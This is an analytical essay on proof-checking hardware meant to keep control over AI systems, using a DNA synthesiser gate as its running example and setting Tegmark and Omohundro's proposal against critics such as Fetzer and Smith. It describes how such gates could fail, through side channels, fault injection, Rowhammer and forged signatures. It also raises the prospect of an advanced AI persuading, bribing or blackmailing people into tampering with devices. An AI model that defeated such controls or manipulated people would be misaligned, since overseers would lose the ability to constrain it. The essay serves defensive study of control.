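# Mathematical soundness and physical assumptions in proof-checking hardware facing superintelligent attackers

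## How a machine can refuse to act without a proof

A proof gate is a device or program that carries out a requested action only after it has accepted a mathematical proof about that action. The proof is formal, meaning every step is written in a fixed symbolic language. A small program called a proof checker, or kernel, checks whether each step follows the rules of a chosen logic. Some AI safety researchers want to put such gates in front of dangerous equipment so people could keep control of AI systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, including superintelligent ones that outperform the best humans at nearly every mental task.

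*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes gates for drones, chip factories, data-centre processors and DNA synthesis machines, and calls such equipment provably compliant hardware. A DNA synthesiser turns a text file of the letters A, C, G and T into a physical strand of DNA. Most customers want a harmless gene, but a few might want a piece of a virus.

A weaker version of the idea is already US policy, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules under which a benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The rules bind only buyers who take federal research money, and they take full effect in October 2027. Everyone who relies on such a machine has to trust the screener's judgement, whereas a synthesiser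 with a proof gate would require a proof that anyone can recheck.

### From the order to the valves

A regulator first writes the specification, the precise statement that a proof must establish. A simple one would be that the ordered strand contains no sequence on a list of hazards. The regulator digitally signs the file that holds the list and the rules. The synthesiser stores the matching public key and loads a rules file only if the key verifies its signature.

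A customer now sends an order along with a proof that the order meets the specification. It doesn't matter whether the customer wrote the proof by hand or had an AI produce it, even if that AI is hostile.

The synthesiser forms the statement to be proved by inserting the letters the customer ordered into the signed specification. If customers could choose the statement, one could send a valid proof that some other strand is harmless. The proof checker then checks the proof line by line and outputs a single bit, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. This bit controls the actuator, here the electronics that open the valves for the chemicals. If the bit is 0, the valves stay shut and the customer gets an error message. If it is 1, the machine makes the strand specified in the statement, but only once.

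With a specification this simple, the machine could skip the proof and search the strand for hazards directly. Proofs become useful when the rule is too complex for the machine to decide directly, for example a rule that this order and the customer's earlier ones cannot be joined, in any combination, into a listed sequence. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes the same distinction between a policy engine, which must compute each verdict itself, and a gate, which only checks an argument.

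Their own gate, the Airlock, is software for AI agents that spend money and send documents on someone's behalf. In their example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send a family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. It would have to prove that the hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, which is false, so the booking fails even though the Airlock does not check for conflicts of interest.

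### Why checking is easier than finding

Suppose that the synthesiser has counted the letters in an order, which gives premise (a), and that the signed rules supply (b) and (c):

- (a) The order has 40 letters.
- (b) If the order has 40 letters, then it is shorter than every listed sequence.
- (c) If the order is shorter than every listed sequence, then it contains no listed sequence.

The logic has one rule: from "if A then B" together with A, one may write B. The customer sends this proof:

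1. The order has 40 letters. (Premise a)
2. The order is shorter than every listed sequence. (Premise b and line 1)
3. The order contains no listed sequence. (Premise c and line 2)

The checker compares line 1 with (a), symbol by symbol. For line 2, it checks that the "if" part of (b) matches line 1 and the "then" part matches line 2. It checks line 3 the same way, using (c). Line 3 is also the statement the specification requires, so the checker accepts the proof. None of these steps requires knowledge of biology. If the order had been 4,000 letters long, premise (a) would have been different and line 1 would have failed the first comparison.

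Finding the proof meant picking the right premise at each line. If there were 20 to choose from each time, a blind search would face 8,000 possible three-line proofs and about 10^130 possible hundred-line proofs, while checking a hundred-line proof takes about a hundred comparisons. Good provers, human or machine, search far more efficiently, but finding a proof is still much harder than checking it. To show how simple a checker can be, Tegmark and Omohundro cite Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

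The belief that finding a solution is harder than checking one is unproven and closely tied to the open problem of P versus NP. The proof check doesn't depend on it. If proofs became trivial to find, honest customers would get their DNA sooner, but a false statement would still have no proof in a sound logic. However, the gate also relies on the signature on the rules. Forging a signature is a search for something that is easy to check, so the gate is safe only as long as that search stays hard.

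### Proof-carrying code

The method dates from the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted an operating system to run small programs from untrusted users inside its protected core, where one bad memory access can do great damage. Necula developed the theory further in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

The operating system publishes a safety policy. A fixed procedure computes a formula, called the verification condition, from the policy and a program's machine code. If the formula is true, the program will stay within the memory it is allowed to use. The program's author proves the formula and attaches the proof. The operating system computes the formula itself, checks the proof against it, and only then runs the program, without supervision. Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, which are programs that select network traffic for an application.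 Each program had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

Proof-carrying code needed no cryptography, because if someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the checker either rejects the result or accepts a program that still obeys the policy. The operating system's owner still had to trust the policy and the checker. Necula estimated that a naive version of the checker's core would take a couple of pages of code. Appel and Felty (1999) later reduced how much of the policy had to be trusted by showing how to prove the rules about data types that earlier systems had built into the logic.

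### What the refusal rests on

Some of the claims behind the synthesiser are theorems. One is that line 3 follows from the premises, and no discovery or engineering can make it false.

The signature depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that some mathematical problem takes too long to solve. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the signer picks a secret number n and publishes the point Q, found by multiplying a known point P on a curve by n. Anyone can use Q to verify signatures. Forgery is infeasible only if computing n from P and Q takes too long to be practical.

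A physical assumption is a claim that a real device behaves like its mathematical model, such as that the valves stay shut on a 0 or that a memory cell still holds what the machine last wrote to it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body, gives an example in which a physical assumption fails while a hardness assumption still holds. A chip multiplies P by n to get Q by going through the binary digits of n, doubling for each 0 and doubling and then adding for each 1. If adding draws a different amount of power from doubling, an attacker with a meter can read n off the power trace. Getting from Q back to n is as hard as before, but the attacker doesn't need to do it because n has leaked through a side channel, meaning timing, power use, radiation or another physical effect of computing that lets information escape.

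The word "soundness" is used for all these kinds of claim, and much of the disagreement about proof gates comes from using it loosely. It means that everything accepted is true in the intended meaning. A logic is sound if its rules lead from true premises only to true conclusions, and anyone can see that the one-rule logic above is sound. A checking program is sound if it accepts only what the rules of a sound logic allow, so a bug can make the program unsound even if the logic is sound. A running device is sound if it shows "accept" only when a sound checking program, executed exactly as written, would accept.

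The last of these can fail even if every line of the program is correct. A brief dip in the supply voltage may flip the bit from 0 to 1, and causing such a fault deliberately is called fault injection. Proofs about chips usually go no deeper than the register-transfer level, which describes the chip as registers and logic updated at each clock tick. How the transistors underneath behave is a physical assumption. Necula and Lee similarly based their proofs on an abstract version of the DEC Alpha processor that leaves out its pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts, because a complete description would have been very complex and hard to trust.

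Ciliberto and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that an Airlock contract holds at every moment from its start to its close, whatever requests and proofs an agent sends. One assumption, "sound checking", covers the logic and the program. Another, "execution integrity", concerns the device and requires that the Airlock run its algorithm as specified. A further assumption is that the contract starts in a permitted state and that a control routine keeps it there between calls.

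Coverage, the remaining requirement, is separate from soundness. It means that the model must include every state the real system can reach. A synthesiser could be sound at all three levels and still make something dangerous if the hazard list lacks a pathogen or the chemistry produces a different strand from the one in the file. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Here it includes the checker, the chip, the wiring to the valves and the rules file, but not the customer or the customer's AI.

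### Which parts need a secret

Security engineers distinguish integrity, which means that nobody unauthorised can alter code or data, from confidentiality, which means that nobody unauthorised can read them. The proof check needs only integrity. Reading the checker's source code, the rules, the hazard list and every bit of memory while the check runs does not help an attacker prove a false statement.

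The synthesiser does not need to hold a secret to verify the regulator's signature either, because it checks the signature with a public key. However, an attacker who could replace that key could also replace the rules. The regulator must keep the signing key secret, but can store it in a vault at its office.

The machine needs to hold a secret if it must give evidence about itself to someone far away. A company that sells chemicals for a synthesiser, for example, might ask before shipping them whether the synthesiser still runs the approved checker. In remote attestation, the device states which software it is running and signs the statement with a key held inside it. The parties to an Airlock contract ask for such a statement before they sign the contract. Anyone who extracts the attestation key can make a doctored machine pass for a genuine one, so the key must stay hidden even if the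 hardware is in the attacker's own laboratory. Protecting the key is one job of tamper resistance, the measures that prevent, detect or respond to physical interference with a device. Some devices, for instance, erase their keys when a sensor detects an intrusion.

### How close the attacker gets

What an attacker can try depends on access, and four levels cover the cases that matter for the synthesiser.

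| Attacker access | What it means for the synthesiser |
|---|---|
| Can only submit proofs | Sends orders and proofs over a network and sees the replies |
| Runs code on the same machine | Has software on the processor that runs the checker, and can time it or compete with it for memory |
| Holds the device | Can open the case, probe the wiring, disturb the power supply and measure what the chip gives off |
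| Influenced its design or manufacture | Has altered the chip's plans, its production or the keys installed at the factory |

Existing protections become weaker towards the bottom of the table. Confidential computing, for example, runs programs in a hardware-protected area of a processor so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change them. The Confidential Computing Consortium considers software attacks in scope, as well as simple physical attacks such as monitoring the memory bus or plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes lengthy, invasive attacks using chip scraping or electron microscopes, and tampering with the processor at the factory. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI judges the technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

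MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, observes in a draft threat model for remote attestation that attackers of embedded devices often have physical access, unlike attackers of cloud systems. A benchtop synthesiser is close to the worst case because it sits in the laboratory of the person whose orders it may have to refuse. An AI can't physically open the device on its own, but Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect that advanced systems could persuade, bribe or blackmail people into doing it.

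At each of these levels of access, how well would the synthesiser's refusal hold against an attacker far more intelligent than its builders? And which of the claims behind that refusal could greater intelligence help the attacker undermine?

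## The case that no intelligence can defeat a proof

A more intelligent attacker is better at most of what attackers do, such as finding bugs, deceiving people and spotting weak points in a design. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, the founder of the AI safety organisation Beneficial AI Research, want a defence that works no matter how intelligent the attacker is. They build on two limits that apply to any intelligence: nobody can prove a false statement in a sound logic, and nobody can break the laws of physics. In *Provable AI Safety*, Omohundro (2024) called these "the only two guaranteed principles" for constraining powerful AI.

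They think the usual safeguards would fail against a clever enough opponent. Testing an AI model can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains. Companies also train models to behave well by rewarding the answers people prefer, but the two cite a theoretical result that this training leaves a model open to hostile prompts unless it removes the bad behaviour completely. Human guards are no safer, since an AI could fake the evidence they rely on. A proof is different because its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or whether anyone finds it persuasive.

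In their scheme, people write the proof checker and, with AI help if they want it, the specification. An AI may write everything else, including the code that will run and the proof that the code meets the specification. Both may be too long for anyone to read, but people only have to understand the specification and the checker, and the checker is short enough for a careful reader to go through every line. It is 300 lines long in the Metamath example. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) gives a figure of 350, and *Regulating AGI* (Omohundro, 2025) cites a version with 708.

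Neither author expects anyone to prove much about a large neural network directly, because its inner workings are too messy. They would use networks to discover useful algorithms, then have an AI rewrite those algorithms as ordinary software that comes with a proof. In a deliberately small example from 2023, Tegmark and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then worked out the method the network had learned and wrote it as a Python program. They proved that the method adds all numbers correctly, including those the network had never seen.

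This part of the plan has progressed quickly. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports tests in which a person wrote only the specification and an AI supplied both code and proof. The AI succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, 44% in Rust, a general-purpose language, and 27% in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. When people supplied the code and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark's group is now verifying the messaging app Signal. He also conjectures that smarter networks can export a larger share of their knowledge into verified code, which would make the scheme easier to carry out as AI improves. In September 2026, he was still pursuing this goal in *Neural network interpretability* (Tegmark, 2026), with networks that export their own algorithms into verified code. All of this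 work concerns software, but the claim that nobody can get around the gate also depends on hardware.

### Contracts that a machine enforces

The hardware part of the proposal starts from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that make a payment when certain conditions hold. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical actions with provable contracts, secure hardware that lets a device act only after checking that the action complies with a formal specification. The check may involve a proof, a digital signature or both. It may also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The synthesiser's proof gate is a provable contract.

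Someone has to be able to change the rules, for example when biologists identify a new pathogen. A provable meta-contract controls how people create and update other contracts. For the synthesiser, it might accept a new hazard list only if two of three agencies have signed it, and never accept one that drops smallpox. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a hierarchy of meta-contracts, with voting procedures and local laws in the middle and basic human values at the top.

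They define provably compliant hardware in two ways. In their main text, it is hardware whose operation is governed by a provable contract. In their table of definitions, it is hardware "provably meeting certain formal specifications", such as a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. Fitting a proof checker to an ordinary synthesiser would satisfy the first definition, but the second also requires a proof about the wiring, the valves and everything else between the checker's output and the finished strand.

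Their boldest claims depend on the second definition. They write that such hardware could no more run forbidden code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. Tegmark explained that he meant "provable" in the strong sense of "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics", not the weak sense of persuading a judge.

If hardware like this existed, regulators would apply it first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the processors that run AI and the factories that make those processors. A processor could, for instance, require a steady supply of digital tokens that soon expire. A regulator could then shut down every AI that depends on the tokens by stopping the supply, without anyone having to prove anything about the AI itself.

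### The hardware problems they set

Tegmark and Omohundro do consider physics. They write that "the core of security in this system rests on the hardware that checks proofs", and they concede that some components of their plan don't exist yet. Several of the research challenges listed at the end of the paper are about making the hardware trustworthy.

The most basic proposal is to develop a mathematical framework for hardware that matches the one for software. Proponents argue that any physical system behaves approximately like some computation, so the task is to put an upper limit on the error in that approximation and work out what it means for the device's behaviour. For example, a model of the synthesiser treats a valve as either open or shut, but a real valve may leak a little when shut. The framework would have to put an upper limit on the leak and then show that so little chemical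 can't add a wrong letter to the strand.

Tegmark and Omohundro set their most ambitious goal for tamper detection. They suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and a precise contract that specifies when the device warns other devices and when it erases its keys. A device could also destroy dangerous materials if someone breaks in. They accept that an attacker with enough energy can destroy any hardware, and that self-destruction gives vandals an easy way to disable a machine. This is tolerable for the synthesiser, because it can't make viruses once disabled, but it would be much worse for a device that has to keep running, such as a power grid controller.

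At one point the paper calls for hardware that is provably safe against "specified levels of attack". A few sentences later it describes proofs of detection of "*every* physically possible attack" as desirable. The first goal is demanding but clear, because someone describes a class of attacks and a proof covers every attack in that class. The second requires a description of everything that physics allows an attacker to do to the device, and a guarantee that some sensor will respond to each attack. Nobody has written such a description, and adding more sensors doesn't provide one.

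The sensors need protection too, because an attacker who controls a camera can feed it false pictures. One proposal is to compare several sensors and develop a formal way to measure how far to trust the combined result. The proposal also includes chips that people can inspect for circuits secretly added during manufacture.

Finally, Tegmark and Omohundro want networks of devices that withstand attacks on some of their members. They start from John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Suppose a synthesiser has three checkers and follows the majority. If each checker errs once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others, then at least two err together only about three times in a million. But an attacker who disturbs a shared power line can make all three fail at once, and then the calculation no longer applies. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that von Neumann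 assumed random failures, and they ask for a version with proven resilience to deliberate attacks.

Two years later, Omohundro still regarded these as open problems. He wrote that people can get trustworthy results from untrusted AI on untrusted computers, but that the hardware that checks the results "must still be secure". An attacker with physical access can probe and alter a chip with tools such as electron microscopes. Large data centres have guards and fences, though he expects them to need stronger protection as robots improve. He considers a device in the attacker's possession much harder to secure, so he recommends designs that work even if only some of the hardware is trustworthy, as blockchains do.

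That advice fits some gates better than others. A thousand computers around the world could check the proof for a DNA order. An attacker would have to corrupt many of them to change the verdict, but a single machine would still open the valves.

### Does a missing proof mean a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue for insisting on proof, even though the hardware is hard to get right. In logic, a model of some axioms is any arrangement of things, real or imagined, that makes all the axioms true. The theorem guarantees that a statement that is true in every model of the axioms has a proof from them. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that, since computers have a finite number of states, there must be some way to violate a safety property that has no proof. They add that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it, and a malicious one will use it.

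The synthesiser makes it possible to test this one step at a time. Take two axioms:

1. If the checker accepts a proof, the output bit is 1.
2. The valves open if the bit is 1 and stay shut if it is 0.

These axioms don't imply the safety property, which is that the valves open only if the checker has accepted a proof. A machine's checker could reject a proof even though the bit is 1, perhaps because the bit was stuck there from the start. Both axioms are true of this machine, yet its valves open without an accepted proof. The completeness theorem guarantees that such a counterexample exists whenever a property can't be proved from the axioms.

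However, the counterexample may not be the machine in the laboratory. Its engineers may have built it so that the bit never becomes 1 without an accepted proof. Then the real machine is safe, and the missing proof only shows that the two axioms leave something out. A third axiom fills the gap:

3. The bit is 1 only if the checker has accepted a proof.

Now the proof takes two steps. If the valves open, the bit is 1 (axiom 2), and if the bit is 1, the checker has accepted a proof (axiom 3).

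In arithmetic, too, a missing proof doesn't imply a real failure. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that the standard axioms for the whole numbers, if consistent, can't prove every true statement about them. Each of these unprovable truths fails in some model of the axioms, but that model contains infinitely large numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the unprovable truth is that every number has some property, nobody, however intelligent, will find an exception among the ordinary numbers.

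This is why Tegmark and Omohundro need computers to be finite. Suppose the axioms list every state of a finite machine and every possible step from one state to the next. All models of these axioms then have the same structure, so a property that fails in one fails in all of them. If a safety property has no proof, some series of steps must therefore lead from the starting state to a forbidden one. This inference is invalid when the axioms describe the machine only partially, and every practical description of a physical device is partial.

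Complete descriptions also grow very quickly. A chip with just 1,000 bits of memory has about 10^301 possible states. Any true safety property has a proof, but the proof may be too long to write down unless the design has structure that allows a shorter one.

In a 2024 exchange with critics, Omohundro argued that software can be verified despite the halting problem, which people often cite as an objection. The halting problem shows that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Omohundro replied that nobody has to verify every possible program, because engineers can design systems with verification in mind. If nobody can predict how long a search will take, the designer can add a time limit and a safe action for when time runs out. It is then easy to prove that the search ends on time, even though the search itself remains unpredictable. This seems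 a good answer for a proof gate, which can refuse any program that arrives without a proof, although it will sometimes refuse safe programs that nobody managed to prove safe.

The argument is weaker when it infers that an AI will find a violation because one exists. For any malicious rules file, the synthesiser would accept some string of bits as the regulator's signature. So no proof can show that a forged signature is impossible, and by the completeness argument the synthesiser has a flaw. In practice the flaw is harmless as long as the hardness assumption behind the signature holds. Tegmark and Omohundro's own contracts use signatures, so they can't hold that every possible violation is usable. Omohundro proposes adding the hardness assumption as an axiom, as cryptographers do, but warns that a false axiom could undo every guarantee that depends on it.

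If a proof exists, the safety property holds in every model of the axioms, including the synthesiser if it is one of them. If a dip in the supply voltage turns the bit to 1 after a rejection, axiom 3 is false of the real machine. The proof remains valid, but the valves open anyway. The proof couldn't have revealed this failure because it assumes axiom 3. Engineers could try to derive axiom 3 from facts about transistors, and those from facts about electrons in silicon, but each derivation would replace one physical assumption with a more basic one.

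### How far known physics helps

Omohundro thinks that this chain of assumptions ends in well-established physics. His critics had objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules. He replied that the fundamental laws of everyday matter are completely known. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Carroll's claim covers energies below 10^11 electronvolts and excludes extreme settings such as black holes and the early universe.

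Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, so an attacker with a laser or an electron microscope stays far inside the range Carroll describes. One critic pointed out that some cosmic rays exceed that range. Omohundro agreed but doubted that an attacker could produce such particles at will, since the most powerful accelerator needs 27 kilometres of magnets to reach about 10^13 electronvolts.

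If Carroll is right, a superintelligence faces firm limits. For example, it can't flip a bit in a distant chip unless some signal or energy reaches that chip. But an engineer can't tell from the laws of physics alone whether a particular memory cell will keep its bit. That also depends on how the chip's atoms are arranged, and nobody can calculate the behaviour of a whole chip from its atoms. Engineers instead use approximations that suit transistors and fill in the rest with measurements. Omohundro's critics emphasized this point, but it doesn't conflict with Carroll's claim, which is only that the basic laws are known.

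Omohundro's favourite example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory cells until bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attack obeys the laws of physics but violates the digital description of the memory, in which reading one row has no effect on the others. Omohundro wants a formal model of the electromagnetic effects, a proof of which access patterns are dangerous, and AI that rewrites programs to provably avoid those patterns. Omohundro repeated the last part of this plan in 2025. The plan could work well, but only to the extent that the electromagnetic model matches the memory chips people own.

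His best reply is that one can prove useful things about a physical system without simulating it in detail. He gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, then the total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

In the ideal model, the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² can't exceed E, which proves that the weight never gets further than √(2E/k) from its resting point.

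The ideal model leaves out pushes from an attacker, but the proof is easy to extend to them. If pushes can add at most W of energy, the weight never gets further than √(2(E + W)/k). This bound holds for every pattern of pushes, including those only a superintelligence would think of. No amount of testing could establish that, and it is the strongest reason to take the proposal seriously. The bound also shows what a proof against "specified levels of attack" would look like for hardware. But whatever limits the attacker to W, whether a wall, a fuse or a sensor, is another physical device that has to behave as its own model predicts.

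Omohundro also conceded that the derivation from basic physics to everyday matter has gaps. For instance, physicists derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of single particles by assuming that particles about to collide have unrelated velocities. Experiments support this assumption very well, but physicists can't yet derive it in general. He would add such assumptions as further axioms. He called this risky against a powerful adversary, because an AI that controlled matter finely enough could make the assumptions false, though he considers that unlikely.

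His precaution is to build systems that people can update as knowledge improves. Someone must then have the authority to change a gate's axioms, and an attacker who gained it could make the gate accept a valid proof from false premises.

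## The case that a proof protects only a model

Critics of proof gates worry most about valid proofs from false premises, a concern that predates the gates. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) illustrates it with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The people who assessed the alarm didn't believe it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting radar signals back to earth, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

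Smith argues that a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the alarm. Software works from a model, a simplified description of the world that leaves some things out. Traffic lights with metal detectors under the road often miss bicycles, for example, because their model assumes that all traffic contains plenty of metal. The specification uses the same model as the program, so a proof that the program meets the specification compares two descriptions with the same omissions. The designers at Thule would probably have left the moon out of their specification, and their program could still have met it.

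A specification can also fail to capture what its author wants. Smith imagines one that asks for two numbers whose product is a given number C. If C is 14, a program that returns 1 and 14 meets the specification, even though the author wanted 2 and 7. If the author then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Smith would say that such proofs establish relative consistency rather than "correctness". He writes that logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. Simulations don't help because they run on the same models.

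### Fetzer's argument about running programs

Smith considered hardware "by far the easiest" part of a computer system to get right. The philosopher James Fetzer thought that even there proof was out of place. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, holds that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract procedures, but not about programs, which have physical effects when a computer runs them. He was attacking Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who had written that deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal every consequence of running it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

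1. Program verification aims to guarantee, by mathematical proof, how a program will perform on a computer.
2. Mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract objects.
3. A running program is a physical process, and people learn how physical processes behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. So program verification can't achieve its aim.

Engineers could prove that the DNA synthesiser's checking algorithm rejects every invalid proof, but not that a particular chip in a particular laboratory will do so tomorrow. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

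In a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten verification researchers, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They rejected line 1 because no researcher had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Hoare had. Hoare's words only partly support this. In a passage quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, he expects confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which makes the exception for hardware that Fetzer wanted.

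The quarrel continued online. In *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position*, Fetzer (1990) insisted that he had criticised only Hoare's view. Martin quoted books from 1982 and 1985 in which verification researchers had already warned that hardware might malfunction. Martin also cited a paper in which Hoare says that proved programs need no tests, and he called this folly. On balance, line 1 seems to describe a few enthusiastic statements better than it describes the field.

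Fetzer had also found a sentence by J Strother Moore, a leading verification researcher: "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Fetzer thought the "if" conceded his point. Martin thought the sentence was a truism, since a car maker could say the same about an engine and its parts. They hardly disagreed about the facts. The proof assumes that the gates behave as described, and someone has to find out whether they do.

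### Barwise and later replies

The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, accepted most of Fetzer's reasoning but not his pessimism. Barwise thought both sides were prone to what he called the Fallacy of Identification, mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it describes. A theorem about a model applies to a computer only as far as the model fits the computer, and usually nobody can prove that it fits. But this is true of all applied mathematics. The mathematician Richard Dudley similarly wrote in a letter to Barwise that people can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to have proved where it will be.

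Barwise also thought that models of computers fit better than most, because people build computers and understand how they work. He quotes William Bevier and two colleagues, who considered the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart too small to matter. That seems right for a chip in ordinary use, but it is less clear for one whose owner is deliberately disturbing the power supply.

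Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, agrees that nobody can prove hardware correct, and suggests writing the exception into the specification. Instead of proving a property P, engineers prove "either the hardware has failed or P". For the synthesiser, this becomes "either the hardware has failed, or the valves open only after the checker has accepted a proof". If the valves open wrongly, the owner can conclude that the hardware has failed and call a hardware engineer instead of a programmer. But the statement gives no protection against someone who makes the hardware fail on purpose, because it would remain true even while the machine produced a virus.

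Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, also refutes Fetzer's literal claim with a specification that is always true, such as "the valves are open or they are not". Any program on any machine provably meets such a specification. The refutation is correct but would be of little use to a regulator.

Lawrence Paulson wrote to the journal against Fetzer in 1989. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), he argues that Fetzer's reasoning works only against someone who wants proofs to replace testing altogether. Even the developers of seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, still test its timing and the parts they left as assumptions. For other products, Paulson suggests testing for overheating and low-voltage attacks.

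He admits that we learn less from testing computers than from testing cars. Someone who has driven a car for an hour has a fair idea of how it will handle a steep hill. A computer is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. An ordinary driver will probably never encounter that condition, but an attacker can search for it.

### The same objection to proofs about AI

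Omohundro's 2024 exchange with his critics began with an essay by Andrew Dickson on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. Dickson's first limitation is that nobody will get strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world, but at best guarantees about rough approximations of it, and only for short periods. He expected readers with experience in applied mathematics to find this obvious, but thought advocates of proof hoped to get around it soon.

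Omohundro answered that bridges stand for centuries because engineers follow precise design rules, which a proof checker could enforce. A proof would show that a design follows the rules. Engineers know from testing materials and watching other bridges that bridges built by those rules stay up.

Another participant liked proof-carrying code but thought its supporters were confusing two tasks. Proving that a program keeps to its intended behaviour, even under attack, is hard but within reach. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet would require a description of every system the program might touch. Proving that a strand of DNA can't indirectly harm people would be harder still, since software's behaviour can at least be simulated exactly.

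Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software testing tool with about a million users, and likes formal verification as one method among several. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects to plans in which a verifier proves an AI safe relative to a safety specification and a model of the world. He argues that this moves the problem without solving it, because someone must then show that the world model is accurate enough. He would prefer researchers to spend that time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

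His example is DNA synthesis. He understands Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a proof that a strand is safe for humans, and says this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. The rule that a strand contains no listed sequence requires far less of the machine, but it also moves the problem to the people who compile the list, who still have to know which sequences are dangerous.

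### Young's limits and physical bounds

Robin Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to give the objection a mathematical form. Let O be whether an order is really harmful and S whether the specification counts it as harmful. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once someone knows S. Young's claim is that, for any ambiguous concept from the outside world,

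I(O; S) < H(O).

Suppose half of all orders are harmful, so H(O) is 1 bit, and the rules correctly classify 90% of harmful orders and 90% of harmless ones. Then I(O; S) is about 0.53 bits, and nearly half of the information about harm is missing from the specification.

Information theory alone guarantees only that I(O; S) is no greater than H(O). To make the inequality strict, Young has to assume that no specification fully determines a concept like harm. This is plausible for "harm" but not for "contains a listed sequence", which is completely precise. The inequality also doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be half a bit or a billionth of a bit.

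Young also considers an AI that must check whether it has understood its instructions. In a simplified version, the instructions contain ambiguous terms with two meanings each, and the AI must find a reading that satisfies a set of constraints. Young proves that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No method solves all such problems quickly unless P equals NP. Young infers that an AI that makes these judgements quickly must be using shortcuts that can fail. A proof gate avoids this problem because whoever wants it to open has to supply the reading.

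Since specifications and self-checks may fail, Young wants to add physical limits on what a machine can do, regardless of its software. Hardware would cap a robot's speed, force and reach. A circuit breaker similarly trips at a certain current, and persuasion can't stop it. A synthesiser, for instance, might accept only cartridges with enough chemicals for 50 letters, although a determined customer could join short strands together.

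So far these physical bounds are only concepts. Young wants to model the circuits and motors of existing robots to find out which limits the hardware enforces, but expects to need help from robotics laboratories. A circuit breaker is immune to persuasion, but anyone who can reach it can bypass it with a piece of wire.

### The outside world and the checking device

These arguments contain two objections that people often treat as one. The first is that the model of the outside world is incomplete, as when a hazard list lacks a pathogen. The second is that the model of the checking device is incomplete, as when a voltage dip turns a rejection into an acceptance.

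McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, distinguishes two kinds of specification for a program that directs planes at an airport. The first covers the program's inputs and outputs. It might require the program to clear a plane to land only after the previous plane has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second, more ambitious kind requires that the planes land safely, which also depends on radios, sensors and pilots who follow instructions.

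The modest specification for the synthesiser is that its valves open only after the checker has accepted a proof about the order. The ambitious specification is that nobody uses the machine to make a dangerous virus. If the model of the outside world is incomplete, the synthesiser can meet the modest specification and still produce something deadly. An incomplete model of the device threatens the gate more directly, because the physical machine may then fail to meet even the modest specification.

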